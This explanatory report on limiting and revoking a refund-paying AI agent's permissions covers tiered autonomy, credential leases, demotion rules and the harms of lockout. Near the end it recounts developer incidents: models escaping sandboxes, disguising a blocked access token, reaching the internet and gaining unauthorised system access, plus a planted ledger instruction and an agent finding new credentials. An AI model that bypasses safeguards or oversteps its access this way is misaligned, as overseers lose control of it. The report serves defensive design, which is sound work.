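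An agent at stage 1 could also get around its limits by asking an agent at stage 3 to pay a $400 claim for it. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, deals with this by applying the lowest level of any agent in the chain. But under Token Exchange, the service receiving a token may base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main contents, and must treat earlier agents in the chain as background information. The server issuing the token would therefore have to apply AWS's rule, by refusing to give the stage 3 agent a token with more permissions than the stage 1 agent could have had.

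### Two published architectures

AWS and Cloudflare have each published a design that enforces permissions outside the model. Both sell services that customers could use to build these designs, and neither has published test results for its design.

AWS's design gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, calculated over its last 50 actions, and assigns it to one of four tiers based on that score. The lowest tier allows only reading, and the highest allows full access with audits afterwards. A gateway outside the agent's process checks every tool call against written policies. It denies anything the policies don't permit, and a matching prohibition overrides any permissions. The gateway also hides tools that the agent's tier forbids. AWS runs some faster checks inside the agent's process, such as a search for known attack phrases, but relies on the gateway to catch whatever they miss.

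The enforcement seems sound, but the evidence used to assign tiers is weaker. Even 50 perfect actions would rule out only error rates above about 5.8%, at the 95% confidence used earlier. If each refund takes five tool calls, 50 actions cover just ten refunds. Accuracy also makes up only 25% of the score. An agent that scores 40 for accuracy and 90 on each of the other four measures gets 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 90 = 77.5, which is above the 76 needed for promotion to the third tier, which AWS calls "Trusted". AWS sets a separate minimum for safety, and a retailer using this design should add one for accuracy. The rules AWS lists also don't require a person to authorise a promotion.

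In Cloudflare's design, the retailer would write a template for each kind of task, and every run would get a short-lived credential limited to what that template allows, regardless of the agent's record. Permissions can only shrink during a run, through a mechanism Silverlock calls a Trust Ratchet.

His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, it can contact the processor and the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the agent until every enforcement point has confirmed that both routes are closed. The agent then reads a ledger containing a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do this, the harness blocks it, and the network would also block any attempt to connect directly.

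The same mechanism would help with the risk of letting an agent both read data and send messages. Once the refund agent has opened a customer's order history, it could lose the ability to email anyone except that customer. It might then legitimately need to ask the carrier about a parcel, which would require a new task. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block some harmless work. He also lists leaks the design can't prevent, including one through an approved destination that an attacker controls, and he considers how to handle an agent that serves several people with different permissions an unsolved problem.

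The two designs work on different timescales, so a retailer could combine them. The agent's stage would determine which templates it may use, and the ratchet would narrow its permissions during each claim. Neither design supplies the refund caps, so the retailer would still have to set them and have the payment service total refunds against them.

### Stop commands, leases and delay

A *stop command* is an instruction to services to refuse all further requests from the agent, and it works only if it reaches them. A *lease* is a permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it, so the agent loses access even if no messages get through.

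AWS's emergency stop is a single policy, issued by an operator, that denies everything. Once the policy is active, typically within seconds, the gateway refuses every tool call. The stop can work this quickly because the gateway checks each call against the current policy.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains that a token can be self-contained, meaning that a service can accept it without checking with the server that issued it. If the retailer cancels such a token at the issuer, the payment service may go on accepting it until it expires. Using a token that the service has to look up every time makes revocation faster but adds a query to every action.

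*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives a formula for how many actions an agent can take after its access is revoked if nothing checks for the revocation. The maximum is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the lifetime of its credential. An agent acting 10 times a minute on a 15-minute credential can take 150 more actions if the retailer revokes access just after issuing the credential. If revocation comes at a random moment in the credential's life, the average is 75.

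| Credential lifetime | Most further actions | Largest payout at stage 2 | Largest payout at stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 150 | $7,500 | $40,000, where the daily cap stops it |
| 5 minutes | 50 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 1 minute | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |

The payouts assume that every action is a refund of the maximum size and that the agent hasn't yet used any of that day's cap. A faster agent would do more damage in the same time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore suggests limiting a credential by number of operations as well as by time. A credential limited to 20 refunds stops working after the 20th, however fast the agent issues them.

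Short leases have drawbacks too. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that refreshing tokens that last about five minutes slows the agent down. If the renewal server crashes, even an agent that is working properly has to stop. The retailer will probably want both methods, with a stop command for speed and a lease in case the command doesn't get through.

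Fast revocation helps only after someone has noticed the problem. The $16,000 exposure at stage 2 is calculated for a problem that takes two days to notice, so revoking access 15 minutes faster would barely reduce it. The same 15 minutes would matter much more at stage 3 if a monitor raises an alarm within minutes.

Cancelling one credential may also leave others working. Under Token Exchange, cancelling a token doesn't automatically cancel a new one obtained in exchange for it. If the agent had just obtained an hour-long token this way, it could act 600 more times. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with scheduled jobs and operations that a service has already accepted. A batch of refunds queued for midnight might go out without another check of the agent's credential. The paper's protocol lists a branch of the work as open or unknown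 until there is evidence that it is closed. The retailer should likewise not consider the agent stopped until someone has checked the queue.

Chains of agents make this harder. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* called passing a revocation down such a chain "largely unsolved", though it pointed to a standard for sharing security alerts between services in near real time. A service could instead check every parent token back to the original, but longer chains would take longer to check. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use, so a warning about the refund agent could immediately restrict the agents working for it, before anyone has cancelled their credentials.

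### Who can switch the agent off

When the developer hosts the model on its own servers, it can refuse the retailer's requests. The agent then can't choose new actions, but queued refunds may still go through and existing credentials may still work. The retailer can't shut down the developer's servers, but it can stop sending requests and cancel the agent's access to the payment service.

If the agent runs on the retailer's machines, the retailer can end the program and cut its network connection, but has to find every copy, including any that restart automatically. The developer can lock the agent out only if the software regularly contacts the developer for permission to keep running, which is a form of lease.

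A user who holds the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's help. The user can copy the model to another computer and, with enough skill, remove any licence check from the software around it. The developer therefore has no dependable way to lock out a user who wants to keep running the model.

The payment service can refuse the agent in all three cases because it can reject a token without controlling the model. For a retailer worried about refunds, the payment service is the most reliable place to block the agent.

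### What lockout can't do

Locking an agent out can't undo a refund that has already reached the customer's card, though the retailer can cancel any still in a one-day hold. Lockout also can't recall copied data. If the agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, cancelling its email access can only prevent further leaks.

Revoking an agent's own credentials may not lock it out if it has obtained others. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to FedScoop, an agent stole credentials and kept finding new routes as defenders cut off its access. After a suspected compromise, the retailer should replace the agent's own credentials and every other password and key it could have read.

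### Harm from the lockout itself

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. Suppose the refund agent marks a claim as settled, emails the customer that the money is on its way, and loses access before paying. No clerk will look at the claim again because the records show it as finished. The payment service should mark claims as settled itself, after paying them, and when the agent is stopped, every unfinished claim should go to a clerk.

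The retailer may also no longer have enough clerks if the people who used to handle the claims have moved to other jobs. A fault that customers did not cause then delays the money they are owed.

Lenders have more experience of this kind of harm. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes Harima, a woman in eastern Uganda whose solar company turned off her lights when she missed a payment. All her neighbours could tell from her dark house that she had no money, and she felt ashamed, although she had understood the terms. In a 2017 survey of 1,327 people in Uganda, 63% were more interested in solar power if they could pay as they went. That share fell to 40% when the researchers explained the lockout. Some respondents said they would have to buy kerosene during a lockout, which would make it harder to resume their payments.

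Lockout can be even more counterproductive when the borrower earns money with the device. Sun-Connect's examples are a motorcycle taxi and a solar irrigation pump. Starter-interrupt devices, which let a lender stop a car from starting, create a similar problem for a borrower who drives to work. Sun-Connect reported that 70% of US borrowers with subprime car loans had one, though that figure is probably several years old. Lockout does increase repayment, as the Ugandan school-fee experiment later found, but the repayment rate doesn't measure how much the locked-out households suffered.

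A retailer that depends on a hosted agent is in Harima's position. The developer could lock it out because of a billing error, or threaten to do so in the week before Christmas to win a price dispute. Outsiders could also cause a lockout if reports of failure trigger an automatic stop. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists false reports as a way to damage a competing agent's reputation, and a rival or an angry customer could use them to shut down refunds. Whoever uses the stop control should have to prove their identity, and the log should record who used it and why.

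The right safeguards depend on the reason for the lockout. If the retailer hasn't paid its subscription, the developer can give notice and allow a grace period of, say, 14 days, because the developer loses only money by waiting. If the retailer suspects the agent of misuse, a grace period would allow more misuse, so the retailer should stop payments at once and explain to the developer and affected customers afterwards.

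A safe fallback reduces the harm in both cases. The agent could drop to stage 0, where it drafts refunds and a clerk sends them, and an expired lease could leave it at stage 0 instead of removing all access. If the agent may be leaking data, even stage 0 gives it too much access, and clerks have to work without it. Some solar companies have tried insurance that keeps customers' lights on when money is short. The retailer could similarly negotiate a contract that requires the developer to keep the agent running at stage 0 during a billing dispute.

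The people affected need a way to appeal to someone who didn't order the lockout and who can read the log. For the developer, this might be a review within two working days. A customer with a frozen refund should be able to reach a clerk who can pay it by hand. Many people in the Ugandan survey asked what they would get back for the days their lights were off. A contract can set that compensation in advance, for example by waiving the retailer's fee for every day of a mistaken lockout.

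## Reducing access after a failure or a change

Compensation helps after a mistaken lockout, but better rules for withdrawing access would prevent many of these lockouts. The retailer should decide in advance which events trigger a review of the agent's permissions, and which of those should lower its stage before anyone has investigated.

### What should reopen a decision

| Event | Example for the refund agent | First response |
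|---|---|---|
| Serious error | It tries to pay a stranger's card or alter a record | Automatic demotion to stage 0 |
| Rising error rate | Wrong refunds go from 1% to 5% | Automatic demotion once a second check confirms the rise |
| Failed monitor | The program that compares refunds with orders crashes | Automatic demotion until it works again |
| Expired approval | Nobody renewed stage 3 by the end of June | Automatic demotion until someone renews it |
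| New model | The developer replaces the underlying model | The new model starts at stage 0 |
| New tool | The agent can now book courier collections | The tool stays off until a person has reviewed it |
| Changed prompt or memory | Staff rewrite the instructions, or the agent has saved months of notes | Review, with a rerun of saved test claims |
| Changed surroundings | A new returns policy or a new kind of fraud | Review, unless a measured limit has already been passed |

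Demotion should be automatic when a program can detect the event reliably and a lot of money could go missing before a person responds. A monitor crashing at 3 a.m. meets both conditions. A new prompt doesn't need automatic demotion, because the retailer controls when it takes effect and can review it first. Even small edits should be reviewed, since rewording the question changed one model's decisions in Pochampally's benchmark.

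### Automatic demotion and human-approved promotion

*The Digital Apprentice* makes demotion automatic and leaves promotion to a person. The agent loses its level on a skill when either of these holds:

ρ(W) > ρ_demote, or u > u_max

As in the promotion rule, ρ(W) is the correction rate. The second measure, u, is the system's uncertainty about inputs unlike those it has handled before. To regain its level, the agent must meet the full promotion criteria again, and a person must authorise it again.

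The argument for this asymmetry is that a needless demotion usually costs much less than leaving a faulty agent in place. Moving the refund agent from stage 3 to stage 2 reduces the retailer's potential loss by $64,000. Suppose a needless demotion costs $1,000 in clerks' time. If a real fault would cause that whole loss, demotion is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 1.5% (1,000 / 65,000). A fairly weak warning is therefore enough to justify demotion. Promotion is rarely urgent, so it can wait for a person to examine the evidence.

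The drawback of reducing access is that good agents lose it too, and they lose it faster than they can regain it. Clerks take over their work in the meantime.

An agent's score can fall even when the agent hasn't got worse. *The Digital Apprentice* distinguishes three causes of a decline: the expert's own methods have changed, the agent has got worse, or the scoring criteria have shifted. Only the second calls for rolling the agent back. If clerks start marking refunds against a new returns policy before anyone has given the policy to the agent, the agent's error rate will jump even though the agent hasn't changed. The retailer can still demote the agent first and look for the cause afterwards, but retraining it would be the wrong fix.

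The paper's proof of concept included no demotions, so it provides no evidence about how often the rule would remove a good agent's access.

### False alarms

Suppose the retailer accepts an error rate of 1% at stage 2 and the agent's true rate is exactly that. A clerk reviews 40 refunds a day, and two errors in a day send the agent back to stage 1. The chance of a demotion on any given day is

1 − 0.99^40 − 40 × 0.01 × 0.99^39 = 0.061

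The retailer would demote the agent once every 16 days on average, even though nothing has changed. If each demotion lasts a week, the agent spends about 30% of its time at stage 1. At that stage, a clerk has to approve all 200 refunds a day instead of reviewing 40, which adds 56 hours of work over the week. That work prevents at most 14 wrong refunds, worth $700 in total.

*The Digital Apprentice* demotes an agent based on its error rate rather than single errors, so that ordinary variation doesn't keep promoting and demoting the agent. This only helps if the window for measuring the rate is long enough. With 40 refunds in a window and the demotion threshold, ρ_demote, set at 4%, two errors are enough to demote the agent, just as they could be under a rule that counts individual errors.

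The retailer could instead count errors over five days and demote the agent if it makes six or more. It could also weight errors by severity. Suppose half of the agent's errors are overpayments of a few dollars, which score one point, and the other half are large errors, which score five. The retailer would then demote the agent if it reached ten points in a day. Or, after finding two errors in a day, the retailer could read that day's other 160 refunds and demote the agent only if they contain at least five more errors.

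| Demotion rule | Average time between false demotions | Chance that five days at a 5% error rate trigger demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Two errors in a day | 16 days | 99% |
| Six errors in a five-day block | 312 days | 94% |
| Ten severity points in a day | 58 days | 79% |
| Two errors in a day, then five more among the other 160 refunds | About 715 days | 98% |

The second check seems best for small refunds. It takes a clerk eight hours of reading about once every 16 days, a much smaller burden than a week at stage 1, and it catches a real decline almost as well as the original rule. The five-day count needs no extra reading but reacts more slowly. After the error rate rises to 5%, the sixth error takes about three days to appear on average, while the daily rule responds in under two.

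Severity points allow a single serious failure to trigger a reduction in access. For example, the retailer can give an altered log entry ten points, so that one is enough. But a fault that overpays many customers by $3 might never reach ten points in a day, so the retailer should also count errors.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the clerk catches all of them. If one confusing product causes several errors together, false alarms will be more common. If the clerk catches only half the errors, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the clerk finds at least two errors on 26% of days instead of 60%. The blocks in the table don't overlap. A rolling five-day count would detect a problem that starts midway through a block, but checking it every day would give the retailer more false alarms.

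Shajari similarly warns against treating one anomaly as proof of failure, because an agent may have a good reason to change course or investigate something unexpected. He suggests recording isolated minor anomalies and reducing authority only if they recur or a second source confirms them, but acting at once on credible evidence of a severe problem. The response can also be milder than a demotion, such as lowering a payment limit or stopping only the affected task. He doesn't propose numerical thresholds and didn't test this part of his design.

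### Continuous authorisation

A system that relies on an error count can reduce an agent's permissions only after the agent has made errors. Shajari's continuous authorisation, a five-step process, is meant to reduce permissions earlier, when the evidence that justified them no longer fits the circumstances.

1. The system collects evidence, such as test results, monitor readings and human reviews, together with the conditions under which each item was obtained.
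2. It checks whether each item is *valid*, meaning genuine and in date, and whether it is *applicable*, meaning that those conditions still hold.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "this agent gets fewer than 1% of small refunds wrong".
4. A written policy converts the supported claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling set by whoever is in charge of the agent.
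5. If the permissions have changed, the system gives them a new version number, called an *epoch*. Each approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved, and the enforcement point refuses any action with an old number.

Shajari summarises the first four steps as

A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P)

A_eff is the authority the agent has now, A is the ceiling, X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E* is the valid and applicable evidence, C is the set of supported claims, and P is the policy.

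Suppose 299 clean reviews justified the refund agent's move to stage 2, and the developer then replaces the model. The reviews remain a valid record of the old model, but they don't apply to the new one. They therefore no longer support the claim about the error rate, and the policy might return the agent to drafting. A batch of refunds already queued for midnight would carry the old epoch number, so the payment service would refuse it if it checks that number just before paying.

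In the main test on Shajari's simulated trading system, market conditions moved outside those in which the evidence had been gathered, while the model, tools and login stayed the same. The agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent lost permission to trade in the live market or place orders by itself. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its permissions under the existing policy. *The Digital Apprentice* would have required a human to authorise them again. Restoring them automatically seems reasonable here because the agent had done nothing wrong, but it would be risky after a serious error.

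Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, though Shajari doesn't report the new limits. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended. In another scenario, two policies received identical evidence about an unfamiliar market. The cautious one cut orders to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. How far to demote an agent therefore depends on both the evidence and how much risk someone chooses to accept.

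These scripted tests are only weak evidence that the program would detect an important change in a real business, because Shajari had already specified which evidence depended on which conditions. If the retailer forgets to record that its reviews took place before a new fraud scheme appeared, the program won't respond to the scheme. Shajari acknowledges that finding such missing dependencies is an unsolved problem. He also didn't test demoting an agent for bad behaviour or promoting one gradually.

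### New models and growing memories

Demoting the agent at every model update would be disruptive if updates arrive monthly. The retailer can avoid most of the disruption by keeping the old model at stage 2 while the new one drafts refunds for the same claims. If the two disagree on 3% of 200 claims a day, a clerk can review all six disagreements in under 20 minutes. The review will reveal claims that the new model handles worse, but not errors that both models make. The new model still needs its own track record before it takes over.

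The retailer has to know about the update first. When the developer hosts the model, the contract should require notice and let the retailer stay on the old version for a while. The retailer can also run the same saved claims every night and look for unexplained changes in the answers.

An agent that saves notes or writes its own procedures changes even when nobody updates it. Shajari describes three responses. The retailer could reduce the agent's authority until new tests are complete, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or leave its authority unchanged because the original tests already covered this kind of change. The third is the only practical choice for a refund agent that adds notes every day, so the retailer should also let it add notes during its trial. If the agent instead writes a new procedure for judging photos, the old evidence about photo claims probably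 no longer applies, but the agent might keep its permission to refund lost parcels.

### Expiry dates and named owners

A much simpler arrangement is to give every permission a named owner and an expiry date. If the agent could use a permission without prior approval, it needs approval again once the date passes, until the owner renews the permission. The refund agent would return to stage 1.

Setting permissions to expire takes little more than a spreadsheet and an enforced date. Unlike continuous authorisation, it doesn't require anyone to list in advance every condition that the evidence depends on. The owner is supposed to ask at each renewal whether the old reasons still hold, which may reveal something nobody had thought to monitor.

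The weakness of expiry dates is delay. With a 90-day expiry, a change at a random time comes an average of 45 days before the next renewal. If the change raised the agent's error rate to 5%, the retailer could lose $22,500 in $50 refunds in that time. Expiry dates should therefore supplement the error count. For a retailer with one agent and a handful of permissions, using both is probably more useful than building a full map of evidence and dependencies, though the map might be worth building for a company with hundreds of agents.

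The owner may also be on holiday when a permission expires. Naming a deputy and sending a reminder two weeks ahead would prevent a missed decision. If the owner tends to renew permissions out of habit, the renewal form could ask for the latest error rate, the results of tests with planted errors and a list of changes since the last decision.

The owner can also set an early trigger, such as reopening the decision if staff reverse two of the agent's actions in a quarter. That might suit an agent that closes a few accounts a month. The refund agent handles about 18,000 refunds in 90 days, and 180 of them would be wrong at a 1% error rate, so its trigger has to be a rate rather than a count.

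### How OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew and restored access

Two AI developers have described withdrawing access within their own companies and later restoring it. They were making decisions about models and training, not testing a deployer's schedule, and neither had a comparison group. Their accounts are still useful for the practical problems they describe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to it in a sandbox. For one task, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and posted the results there. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split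 the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when it ran its code.

OpenAI paused access after incidents like these. It wrote new tests based on them and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because each step of a workaround can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low severity.

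OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and later adjusted them to cause fewer needless interruptions. That order makes sense, but OpenAI didn't publish catch rates or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't judge how much the adjustment reduced safety, if at all.

OpenAI notes that a model won't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour when replayed, which also limits what the retailer can learn from replays. If an agent repeats a fault in one replay out of ten, a single clean replay is almost no evidence that a repair worked. The retailer would need 29 clean replays to rule out a repeat rate of 10% with 95% confidence.

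Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a wider set of pauses, made after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and briefly stopped its own. Before restarting, it added a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to commit to new rules, such as checking that the environment is sealed before every test.

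Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed most of the training, but some environments were still paused, pending either a manual review or a better version of the blocking program. The retailer could also restore a demoted agent in stages, starting with the types of claim that the fault didn't affect.

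In an earlier pause, in April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. But it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The retailer should therefore have a second person recheck a sample of dismissed alarms.

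Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also incomplete. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others of similar severity. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four independently. A retailer that restores an agent after repairing only the first fault it finds could leave a second one in place.

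OpenAI had to pause again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger containment it had built by then. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI did not restore live internet access, and the models now practise on stored copies of web pages instead.

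Outside confirmation of OpenAI's fixes has been slower. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Before the refund agent returns to stage 3, the head of payments should have someone other than the developer test the repair.
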